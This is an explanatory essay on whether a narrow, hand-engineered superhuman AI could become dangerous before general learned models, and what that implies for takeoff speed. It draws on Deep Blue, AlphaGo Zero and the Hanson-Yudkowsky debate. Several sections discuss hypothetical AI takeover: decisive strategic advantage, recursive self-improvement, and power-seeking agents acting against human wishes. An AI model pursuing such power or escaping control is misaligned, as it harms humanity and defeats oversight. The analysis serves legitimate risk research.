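# Could a narrow, engineered superhuman AI arrive before a general learned one, and what would that mean for takeoff?

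## What is meant by narrow, general, engineered and learned

People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which kind of system will first outperform humans at a decisive task, meaning one on which superhuman performance would be enough to cause great harm or sharply speed up AI progress. Designing better AI is one candidate. The first such system might be one that engineers build by hand for a single task, or one that learns most human skills, including the dangerous ones, through training.

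The order of arrival matters because it affects how much warning anyone gets. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on a related dispute, explains that if AI passes human ability gradually, people can see it coming, test systems slightly below human level and win government support. If the change is sudden, people have to prepare safety methods in advance, with no chance to test them. A specialised system that looked like an ordinary tool until it became superhuman at AI design could cause such a sudden change, though whether it would is a large part of the argument.

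### Range of tasks and source of ability

"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks a system can do. A narrow system performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, while a general system performs well across most cognitive tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper on levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), grades performance separately from range, against adults who have the relevant skill: "competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "exceptional" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. A general system's grade is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so it can perform far better on a few. In September 2023, the paper placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "emerging", the lowest level of general AI, but rated them competent at short essays and simple code.

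Because of this unevenness, a general system can also develop a dangerous skill early. Morris and colleagues warn that a system that acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning may be a dangerous combination. A model that is superhuman at one thing is still general if it does most other things well.

Where to draw the line between narrow and general AI is partly a matter of taste. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into the separate abilities psychologists measure in people. The policy term "general-purpose AI" has a much lower threshold. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, on its page for the *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), applies it to systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and translating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025),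 in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five levels of generality, the highest for a system that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. They objected to Morris and colleagues' treatment of generality as binary, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria.

"Engineered" and "learned" describe where a system's ability comes from. In an engineered system, people designed the structure specific to the task: its rules, its features, its search, and its division into parts. A learned system gets its abilities mainly from training on data or experience, using a method that would work for many tasks. The definition of generality doesn't specify where ability comes from. Morris and colleagues make this a principle, defining AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Both narrow and general systems could therefore be either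 engineered or learned, at least in theory.

| | Engineered | Learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program (mostly learned) |
| General | Cyc, a hand-written store of common sense (meant to be general) | A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT |

Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, is about as engineered as a successful AI system gets. Its designers' paper, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), describes 480 purpose-built chips that together searched 126 million positions a second on average in the longer searches of that match. The machine scored a position by adding up values for roughly 8,000 patterns, from a piece on a particular square to the safety of a king. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team spent most of its time on these patterns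 and added some to fix specific problems it had seen in the games.

AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It was just as narrow. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that it could not play on a board of a different size without retraining, or answer a simple question such as whether black has more stones than white.

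Cyc belongs in the cell for general engineered systems more for its ambition than for its achievements. Its creator, Doug Lenat, set out to give a machine common sense by having people write the knowledge down, one logical statement at a time, for an "inference engine" that would deduce what followed. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, present it as a route to AI whose every step of reasoning a person can audit. They acknowledge that a logic rich enough to express anything one can say in English normally makes the engine far too slow, but they say Cyc has ways around this. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of old predictions about AI, gives a count of 25 million axioms from the company behind Cyc, and concludes that machine learning has surpassed Cyc at basically everything, although Cyc still appears to have customers.

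The famous engineered systems are narrow and the famous general ones are learned, which is probably why people so easily confuse the two distinctions. This confusion leads to mistakes about systems like AlphaGo Zero, in the top right of the table, which is narrow but learned. It is decent evidence that a narrow system can get far ahead of any general one at its task, but much weaker evidence that building such a system by hand is the way to do it.

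### Why most systems are mixtures

Marcus offers a compact way to think about the second distinction:

cognition = f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in formats for representing information, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* at a minimum, such as a rule for adjusting the system after a reward. Marcus argues that no working system is a blank slate in this sense. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem, so choosing one already builds in an assumption about the problems it will meet.

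Hardly anything sits at the opposite end either. Even Deep Blue had some *e*. Campbell and colleagues used a database of 700,000 games to nudge its opening moves towards those that grandmasters favoured. With an automated tuning tool, they also found that they had set the weights for the pawns sheltering a king systematically too low.

People can engineer at least five parts of a system, and each can be hand-made while the others are not:

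- Knowledge, meaning explicit facts about the domain, like Cyc's axioms or the 4,000 or so positions in Deep Blue's opening book.
- Features, the patterns a system looks for in its input, such as a rook on a file with no pawns in its way.
- The search procedure, which settles what possibilities the system examines and how deeply. Deep Blue looked further ahead along lines where one side had few reasonable replies.
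- The division into modules. One processor in Deep Blue searched the first few moves, others took over from there, and the chess chips finished the job.
- The learning rule, by which data or experience changes the system. People normally write this part even when they write little else.

AlphaGo Zero's builders and critics disagreed mainly about how to count these parts. The system's paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), describes an algorithm with no "domain knowledge beyond game rules". Marcus replied that the programmers had supplied the tree search, a network layout suited to the board, and a way to exploit the fact that a Go position is equivalent when rotated. Both sides seem to have had the facts right, but they differed over whether a method that works for many board games counts as knowledge of Go.

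A rough test is how much people would have to rewrite to move the system to another task. Deep Blue would need nearly everything rewritten, since its chess patterns were etched into silicon. AlphaGo Zero would need changes to the rules, the board layout and the treatment of symmetry, but could keep its learning procedure. A large language model often needs only new instructions from the user. People designed the transformer, the type of neural network inside most language models, but the same design works for both translation and programming, so it is not task-specific structure. The difference between these systems is transfer, the use of abilities learned on some tasks to perform others. The columns of the table are best read as the two ends of a scale.

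### Takeoff, discontinuity and lumpiness

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Its start date and length can vary independently. The start date affects how long people have to prepare, and the length affects how long they have to react. For example, a takeoff that began next year and lasted a decade would leave little time to prepare but a good deal of time to react.

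Estimates of how long takeoff will last also depend on the starting point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known proponent of a fast takeoff, has defined "fast" as weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades. Astral Codex Ten gives his estimate as a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slower takeoff, prefers to measure it by economic growth. He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently takes about 25 years to double.

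Much of the argument about takeoff turns on whether progress will be "discontinuous", and people use that word for three different things.

One kind of discontinuity is a jump in level. The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above its past trend, and sizes it by the years of earlier progress it equals. Suppose a test score has been rising by 10 points a year, and the trend points to 110 this year. If a new system scores 160, it is 50 points above the trend, which is a five-year discontinuity. AI Impacts gives an example of about that size, a 2007 jump in computer chess ratings worth a little over five years. The method requires some judgement about how to extend the old trend. It also breaks down when a measure starts from zero, so AI Impacts sets such cases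 aside. For example, a new brand of scooter starts with no scooters made, so its first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress.

People also call a sudden rise in the growth rate discontinuous. Suppose the score is on trend this year but climbs by 40 points a year from now on, instead of 10. After two years it is 60 points above the old trend, though it never jumps. The usual reason to expect such a rise is recursive improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. AI Impacts does not class this loop as a discontinuity in the strict sense, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, but grants that it could look much like one from the outside.

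A jump in effect on the world can happen without either of the other two kinds. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200, though the growth rate is the same. This is the sense in which narrow systems matter most, because ability at a decisive task could climb smoothly for years, with few people watching, and still change the world abruptly once it passed the level the task requires.

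Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. In a 2008 list that appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson included "lumpy design" among the factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, the bigger the gap. Hanson holds that most software comes from many small lumps. In *How Different AGI Software*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that a single innovation makes less difference to a broadly capable program because it has so many other parts. If that is right, an innovation of a given size should improve a narrow system more sharply than a general one.

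### The debate since 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom", in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and they debated it again in person in 2011. DeepMind's Go programs revived the argument when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. Within days, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because a simpler design had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better for it. Hanson answered that one more powerful tool for a narrow job was little evidence about systems as broad as the economy. In late 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar exchange with Christiano, who had become the main defender of gradual progress. Meanwhile, the evidence was shifting towards general models.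 In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models, in which a simple standard design with a lot of computing power beat all sorts of more specialised algorithms.

In late 2026, general models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved famous conjectures in mathematics, a subject that Morris and colleagues listed among such models' weak points in 2023. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there.

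## The case that a narrow engineered system becomes dangerous first

The argument that a hand-built specialist could be the first dangerous AI has no single author. People have defended parts of it in separate places, often while arguing about something else, and nobody seems to have defended all of it. In its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. Great harm takes superhuman ability at one decisive task. An AI that beats every human defender in one dangerous field can be useless at everything else.
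2. One task is easier to master than all of them. It usually comes with a clear measure of success, and a system that does only that task needs fewer parts.
3. Designers who understand a task can write that understanding into the system. A general learner has to discover the same structure for itself, which costs data and computing power.
4. Progress on single tasks is lumpy. One good idea can take a system a long way, so it may pass the dangerous level with little warning.
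5. Therefore, a narrow engineered system may become dangerous before any general system exists.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a narrow system is easier to build than a general one, other things being equal. A general system could still come first, because much of the money and talent in AI now goes into general models. Of the four premises, the claim that one ability is enough has the most supporters, and the claim about hand-written structure has the fewest.

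### Whether one ability is enough

Early writing on AI catastrophe mostly assumed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI quickly becomes far better than people at everything and could then presumably take over the world. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala asked which abilities an AI would need to take over, and at what level relative to humans. He answered that it would need some offensive ability strong enough to overcome humanity's defences. A hard takeoff would guarantee this, but sufficient skill at biological warfare might also be enough.

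In a 2018 chapter on "disjunctive" scenarios, in which any one of several separate routes would be enough for disaster, Sotala calls such abilities "crucial capabilities". The chapter focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but crucial capabilities could, in Sotala's view, emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence. The usual standard for danger in this literature is a "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough to dominate the world completely. Sotala adds a lower one, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI that destroyed itself and much of civilisation would meet this lower standard even though it would never rule the world.

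Most of Sotala's scenarios still involve a general AI, though possibly a "dumb" one that has the abilities needed for a takeover and few others. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea directly to narrow systems. Their leading example is a computer virus that contains narrow AI and adapts itself to many kinds of hardware. The AI might be superhuman at finding software flaws or writing phishing emails. They don't think a virus that hit only one kind of target would cause a catastrophe, which they define as human extinction or the end of civilisation. They argue that a catastrophe would take many viruses at once, or one that could reach almost all computers, and that somebody would probably have to design the attack to do as much damage as possible.

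The level of skill required also changes, because Sotala's threshold is relative to the defence and defenders can use AI too. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a paper that models ground invasions and cyberattacks, finds that growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. This makes intuitive sense in software, because defenders who search hard enough will eventually fix most of the flaws an attacker could find. If that's right, a specialised attack tool is most dangerous when it is new and few defenders have one. It's less clear that biology works the same way, because a defender who learns of a new disease still has to develop a vaccine and get it to people.

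An AI can be dangerous without any superhuman ability. Sotala observes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. A mediocre AI connected to something dangerous could also do great harm. Turchin and Denkenberger note that computer mistakes have been one of the main causes of nuclear near misses, and that quick human intervention, such as Stanislav Petrov's in 1983, prevented war. A narrow system can therefore be dangerous because it is bad at its job. That risk is real, but it differs from the one in the argument above.

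### Feedback, parts and hand-written structure

The chess and Go programs are the best evidence that specialising helps. Yudkowsky gave a more theoretical reason in 2021, in a written discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn. He was confident that an AI well above the mathematician John von Neumann's level could improve itself explosively, but unsure how far below that level the process could begin. He thought it might begin with an AI "in some sense dumber than human" if the AI's components were more modular than a human's and easier to test one at a time. Engineers aim for modular, testable parts, so this gives some support to the idea that an engineered system could become dangerous early. But Yudkowsky was discussing an AI that rewrites itself, and he said only that he couldn't rule this possibility out.

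Tasks that could do great harm rarely give clear feedback, however. Most of them involve other people, physical materials or both, so their results are harder to score than those of a chess game, where the rules determine who has won.

In the comments on AlexMennen's *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (2017), a LessWrong forum post, Turchin suggested that an AI might treat military planning and geopolitics as games, like the ones AI already wins. Another commenter replied that the set of possible moves is undefined, or at least very large. A third brought up Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who forecasts conflicts with computer models. His models may have outperformed people for decades, but only after a person has worked out how to describe the conflict. He proposed, for example, that Israel and the Palestinians share their tourism revenue. The third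 commenter doubted that a game-playing AI would come up with this unless a human had thought of it first.

The premise about feedback is strongest for tasks done inside a computer. An attack on a test copy of a program either works or doesn't, and a new AI design gets a better or worse score, although results in AI research as a whole may be much less clear-cut.

Nobody in this debate seems to argue that hand-written structure would lead to a dangerous narrow system. Marcus thinks built-in structure makes AI work better, but he doesn't argue that it makes a dangerous specialist likely. The closest precedent is "seed AI", an idea popular with Yudkowsky and his colleagues in the early 2000s. Soares and Bensinger, who began working with Yudkowsky later, explain the reasoning in their 2022 essay *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They explain that in 2003 neither deep learning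 nor anything else worked very well, so it was reasonable to guess that people would have to understand intelligence before they could make progress. Once they did, they could build a small, clean AI and let it take over improving itself.

On Soares and Bensinger's account, people never gained much of this understanding and instead found fairly brute-force methods that worked without it. That counts against the premise, at least as a guide to where AI progress comes from. A seed AI was also supposed to eventually become a general reasoner, so its success would not have been a case of a narrow system arriving first.

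Designers also have more to contribute on tasks that people already do well than on tasks where nobody knows what superhuman performance would look like. Deep Blue overcame this limit because its search could apply modest chess knowledge to millions of positions a second. The designer of a biological agent has no equivalent search unless a computer can predict what each design would do, and the best predictors in biology learned from data. One example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, though its engineers also built in a good deal of structure suited to the task.

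### How much warning people would get

Hanson thinks a single innovation matters less to a broad program than to a narrow one, which supports the premise about lumpy progress. He uses this view to argue that general AI will arrive gradually, and doesn't himself argue that a narrow system will become dangerous first.

Turchin and Denkenberger think the harm from narrow AI viruses would depend largely on how quickly they appear. If the viruses appear gradually, antivirus companies can prepare and people can switch off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough, or a set of surprise attacks timed to coincide, "could spell doom". Turchin and Denkenberger don't argue that a sudden breakthrough is more likely than gradual progress, though.

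AlexMennen expects risks that don't involve an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive improvement) to be easier to predict, because the AI's abilities don't shoot up, and expects that people could deal with them nearer the time. This doesn't quite contradict the premise, since the comparison is with an AI that redesigns itself. A narrow system could give more warning than that AI and still give less than an ordinary general one.

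There are also reasons to expect little warning even if progress is smooth. The dangerous level depends on defences that may be untested, so a system could pass it without anyone realising. Developers may also keep the system secret. Turchin and Denkenberger think one route to a decisive advantage is for the secret service of a nuclear superpower to use narrow AI to help it exploit the military forces, information and money it already has. Such an organisation would have no reason to publish test scores, whereas general models that companies release to the public have millions of users, who tend to notice what the models can do.

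### Danger before self-improvement

In the older view that Turchin and Denkenberger take from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI's power grows steadily until it can improve itself, then quickly surpasses everyone else's. The AI becomes dangerous after it improves itself. If that order is wrong, an AI that never redesigns itself could be dangerous, and a narrow system becomes a more plausible candidate for the first dangerous AI.

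AlexMennen gives the clearest argument that an AI could gain a decisive advantage before it starts an intelligence explosion. An AI starts an intelligence explosion when it is sufficiently better than human researchers at creating AI, and gains a decisive advantage when it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world. Which happens first depends on which skill comes more easily to AI. In 2017 AI could not do much AI programming, so it would not have been very surprising if that skill had turned out to be unusually hard for AI. AlexMennen adds that an AI may choose not to build a more capable successor if it can't ensure that the successor shares its preferences.

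The first of these reasons now looks weak, because AI development no longer seems especially difficult for AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up the work, though no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people. The argument about motives remains plausible. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the legal scholar Salib questions the standard assumption that an AI would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib also warns that concentrating on unimportant paths to danger could lead people to overlook the most important ones.

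Soares and Bensinger describe a similar order of events, but for different reasons. They think that if the first generally intelligent AI is sufficiently "complex and kludgy", it might master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understands itself well enough to make improvements. This supports the premise that one ability is enough to make an AI dangerous, but not the conclusion that an engineered specialist comes first. The AI they describe is general, and it can't improve itself because nobody designed it cleanly. An engineered system ought to be easier to improve, because its builders know what each part does. Krakovna (2015), *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, also concerns general AI.

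Yudkowsky's idea of a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI comes closer to an engineered system. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* defines this as a powerful AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that doesn't extensively modify itself. Its advantage might come simply from running on a very large computing cluster. The example given is an AI that works out protein folding and builds nanotechnology while its makers continuously monitor what it does.

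This precedent is weaker than it looks because algorithms "akin to deep learning" qualify. The builders have to understand the method, but the system's ability can still come from training. The proposal is also a safety measure, since restricting AI to known algorithms would make several control problems much simpler, though it would give up whatever ability self-improvement would have added. Arbital says that nobody knows whether an AI of this kind could be the first to reach a decisive level of ability. AlphaFold has since provided a partial test. It largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes in 2020, but the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky had in mind did not follow, so that ability was not decisive by itself.

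One commenter on the Arbital page saw no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and an AI that does AI design. A reply argued that the difference is human understanding: a neural network changes during training, but the algorithm stays the same, and people still know roughly what is going on. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Arbital points out that humans can't rewrite their own brains but did invent calculators, and an AI banned from modifying itself might similarly build tools to do its thinking in some other way. The approach also works only if a developer that forgoes AI help can keep up with its competitors. In late 2026 that seems doubtful, since Anthropic says AI help speeds up its work.

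### Designing a dangerous biological agent

Supporters of this argument most often use biology as their example. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that someone could use narrow AI to design many dangerous viruses, and say they left some items out of their list of threats to avoid giving terrorists ideas. More recently, *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, from the AI publication Transformer, says that an expert with bad intentions needs only a model with powerful biological capabilities to develop a novel weapon.

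In broad outline, though, design is one stage of several.

| Stage | What a design tool contributes | What it leaves to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding to do it | Nothing | Intent, money and a plan |
| Design | Candidate designs and predictions about them | Asking the right question and judging which answers to trust |
| Production | A specification | Materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill |
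| Testing | Predictions, which may be wrong | Experiments and time |
| Use | Nothing | Organisation and secrecy |

When every stage has to succeed, modest help with all of them can raise the overall chance of success more than superhuman help with one. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has an independent 50% chance of getting through each of the five stages. Its overall chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A perfect design tool would raise the chance at the design stage to 100%, which would double the total to about 6%. Help that raised the chance at every stage to 90% would bring the total to about 59%.

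The result is very different for a group that lacks only the design. If it has a 90% chance at each of the other four stages and a 5% chance at design, its overall chance is about 3%, the same as before. The perfect tool raises this to 66%. So the danger of a narrow tool depends heavily on who has it. This is consistent with Transformer's example of an expert who already knows what to do with the answer.

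Automation could also reduce the work that the tool leaves to others. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a machine, presented by the biologist Craig Venter, that can turn digital designs into biological material without human participation, and they argue that such technology needs protection against unauthorised access. But a design tool connected to such a machine would handle both design and production, making it somewhat less narrow.

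The case also fits the premise about feedback poorly. A design program can score its candidates any number of times, but the scores are its own predictions, and someone has to do an experiment to find out whether they are right. Better design doesn't remove the delay this causes.

### When people supply the breadth

As with biology, most ways of doing great harm require breadth, because plans meet unforeseen obstacles that a system that does only one thing can't get past. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) makes a related point about the economy. Narrow AI often needs major changes, or a complete redesign, before it can do a new task. As companies automate more work, the remaining bottlenecks are the jobs that require an adaptability narrow systems don't have. Sotala concludes that this strengthens the incentive to develop general AI. The same reasoning suggests that a narrow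 AI acting alone would get stuck.

A narrow system doesn't have to act alone, because people can supply the breadth it lacks. The British "bombe" machines, which broke the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, are a good precedent. They were about as narrow and as engineered as machines can be. They ran through possible cipher settings far faster than any person could, and helped to give the Allies an enormous advantage in information. But they couldn't work until someone had guessed part of the original message, and their results were useful only because a large organisation intercepted the signals, translated them and acted on them.

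This reply keeps the argument sound but changes its conclusion, which is now that a narrow engineered tool may let people do great harm before any general AI exists. That is a danger of misuse, whereas the best-known worry about AI concerns systems that act on their own. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out that worry as a six-premise argument about highly capable agents that make plans, understand the value of power and seek it against human wishes. A program that only designs molecules on request does not plan, understand the value of power or seek it.

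Those who warn about narrow AI largely accept the distinction. Transformer concedes that loss of control depends on general AI. Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI catastrophes by the level of the AI and by who or what is responsible. For narrow AI, they list human error, human terrorism and people who knowingly take risks, but not an AI with harmful goals of its own. The closest case, which they class among errors and bugs, is ransomware that earns money and still depends on people, whom it pays, to add new capabilities to it.

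The reply does, in a sense, bring general intelligence back in, since a group of people with a tool can do most cognitive tasks. But people were always general, so the tool has made one kind of harm easier without bringing general AI any closer. Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger from superintelligence also lies here, in the power it will confer and the lower barriers to dangerous technology, whether or not the AI ever escapes anyone's control.

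Misuse calls for different precautions. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that methods for controlling a superintelligence would mostly not apply to narrow AI, because narrow AI depends on humans. If a design tool has no values of its own, trying to improve them will do little to stop an owner who wants to cause harm. But people have to recruit helpers, buy equipment and talk to each other, and police and intelligence services can look for signs of this. People also get tired and change their minds, and one person can direct only so many systems at once.

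A government is the hardest case, since it can do all this legally and on a large scale. But Turchin and Denkenberger think that AI without self-improvement would give a much less overwhelming advantage than a superintelligence would, and that a state might have to fight a physical war to use that advantage.

Time is also running out for a narrow system to become dangerous first. Transformer expected the first risks to society as a whole to come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". But the general models of late 2026 can handle long software jobs, so they can supply some of the planning and troubleshooting that a narrow tool once had to get from people. A specialised program is still narrow when a general model operates it, but if the two cause a disaster together, the narrow system can't be said to have become dangerous first.

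Misuse of a narrow tool would also usually have little effect on takeoff. Someone could use a weapon-design program to kill many people without making AI any more capable. A program for designing AI is the exception, because AI researchers would supply the breadth it lacks and could use it to build a general system.

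## The case that narrow success says little about general capability

How soon a program for designing AI could lead to a general system depends on how much more a general system needs than a narrow one. Some people think it needs so much more that success at any single task is hardly evidence about general capability. Robin Hanson, the best-known defender of this view, set it out most fully in two exchanges with Eliezer Yudkowsky about Go programs, in 2016 and 2017.

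### Products and nations

In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that recent progress in Go had confirmed his predictions from the 2008 debate. Hanson answered by comparing firms with nations. A firm can keep a small team's work secret, and a single good idea can transform one of its products. A nation's economy combines the work of many firms, so no single idea changes it much, and it grows far more steadily. A nation would also hurt itself badly if it closed its borders and stopped sharing with other nations.

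Hanson thinks software follows the same pattern. A Go program has the scope of a product. He defines a general AI as one nearly as competent as a person at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, so its scope is more like that of a nation. AlphaGo could therefore be the work of a small team, and improve in large jumps, without being unusual among software products. If general AI also follows the pattern, many teams in many firms will build it, sharing as they go, and none will get very far ahead.

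Yudkowsky disputes an assumption behind this comparison. A nation has breadth because millions of people do different jobs, but one human brain can learn most of those jobs. In passages that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes from the earlier debate, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could automate a job such as biology research without building something that could learn many other jobs. If he is right, a general AI could have the scope of a nation and still be a single product.

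Hanson said he could be persuaded by a formal dataset of software projects and their innovations, showing how widely each innovation applied and how large a gain it brought. If some kind of AI software had innovations that were both broader and lumpier than usual, researchers could use the data to estimate the chance that one small team ends up with a large share of the world's AI power. Nobody seems to have built this dataset.

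One of Hanson's readers offered a very small piece of evidence from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program that won the challenge to beat the best human players had gained about 400 rating points in its last year. A couple of changes contributed about 80 points each, a few contributed 25 to 35, and many small ones made up the rest. This is roughly what Hanson would expect, since even the largest change contributed only a fifth of the total. But Arimaa is as narrow as Go, so by his own argument it can't show much about general AI either.

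### One more tool

The second exchange was about AlphaGo Zero, which did not use human knowledge of Go. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's position, human knowledge about each subject was a "bulwark" that would keep AI from gaining many abilities quickly. Hanson also expected that adapting AI to any one field would take components from many suppliers, which would stop a single laboratory from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero needed few components. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's special expertise, or both.

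The speed of progress in Go also impressed Yudkowsky, who had expected it to be slower and lost money betting on that. In two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, and no program redesigned itself along the way.

He anticipated the reply that Go is a closed world, where a program can produce all the experience it needs by playing against itself. He pointed out that humans had the same rules and still took centuries. He said anyone who now wanted to rely on the real world being much harder to learn than Go should write that assumption down and look for evidence against it.

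Hanson argued instead that most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, and that managing this complexity is usually the hard part. In such systems, the many details matter much more than the overall design. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists, or linear regression, which fits a line to data to make predictions. These tools have not brought anyone close to general AI. AlphaGo Zero added another, and Hanson saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or even close to the last.

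In the comments on Hanson's reply, a reader compared this picture to a toolbox. Each tool does one small job, and none can build a whole wardrobe or chest of drawers. Together they can build almost any piece of furniture, because the same small jobs keep coming up.

Another reader objected that Go programs had become less complicated. The first AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and AlphaGo Zero merged the two, so a better tool had replaced details instead of adding to them. Hanson answered that a large terrorist attack is, strictly speaking, evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every day without one is then evidence that they aren't, and the whole record may show no change. He thought the discovery of one more big tool should be weighed against the whole record in the same way.

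That is a fair point about a single event, but it implies that a long run of such events should be strong evidence. A reader who leaned towards Hanson said his view would shift if AI systems kept gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex. Language models from GPT-2 onwards have since provided much of that evidence.

But some of the complexity remained. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written in 2023, observes that developers train these models on a significant fraction of everything people have written, and that choosing the mix takes skill. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists 18 people for work on the data, more than for work on the architecture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways.

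The general systems depend heavily on accumulated human knowledge, as Hanson would have guessed, while AlphaGo Zero managed without it. But a simple design has also worked across a much wider range of subjects than his comparison with a nation suggests. Yudkowsky has since said that he argued for something like this in the original debate, but the reviewer searched the text and found no clear statement of it.

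### Training on the task, or carrying skill over to it

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo drew a distinction that helps explain why Go is a poor guide to general capability. In what he calls the task-based approach, people optimise a system separately for each task. He compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that engineers still have to adapt to every use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no specific training because it can reuse what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's example was GPT-2, which set records on several language tasks although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in a text. People also generalise this way, since almost nothing in human evolution or childhood is practice for the jobs adults do.

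Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero are both task-based in this sense, though the first was engineered and the second mostly learned. Ngo treats the task-based and generalization-based approaches as ends of a spectrum, because the division between tasks is partly arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and other games, trained by playing itself and then played other opponents, which could count as one task or two.

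Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data are plentiful, but to fail for jobs like running a company. A chief executive sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches, and doing these well depends on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors, the government and how all of them will change. Nobody can simulate all of that in enough detail to train an AI on it. An AI couldn't learn the job from past examples alone either, because training by trial and error often takes billions of steps even for much simpler tasks, and there have been far too few chief executives. Ngo concluded that an AI would do such jobs well mainly by carrying over skills from tasks with more data, and that this would happen long before anyone could train one for them directly. He was therefore sceptical of the engineer Eric Drexler's view that task-based systems will reach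 superhuman performance on a wide range of complex tasks.

Ngo was confident that the task-based approach would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the other approach did, and this has mostly come true. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, with far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on comparable roads, according to its crash data. The cars still drive only in areas Waymo has prepared for, and they can get advice from remote workers. Waymo's researchers have also built experimental driving models on top of Gemini, Google's general model, which makes the two approaches harder to tell apart.

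Mathematics is a less clear case. Ngo thought that task-based methods might automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics, given the right data. General models have produced the most famous results in mathematics, but their developers also train them heavily on mathematical problems, so both approaches deserve some of the credit.

### Buying skill

*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that several "grand challenges" in AI were solved by systems far less general than people had thought necessary. People had sensibly but wrongly expected chess or Go to require a general mind, and Chollet (2019) explains the mistake in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would work for learning many other things. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence that a person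 is intelligent, but a machine may have got the same skill in some other way.

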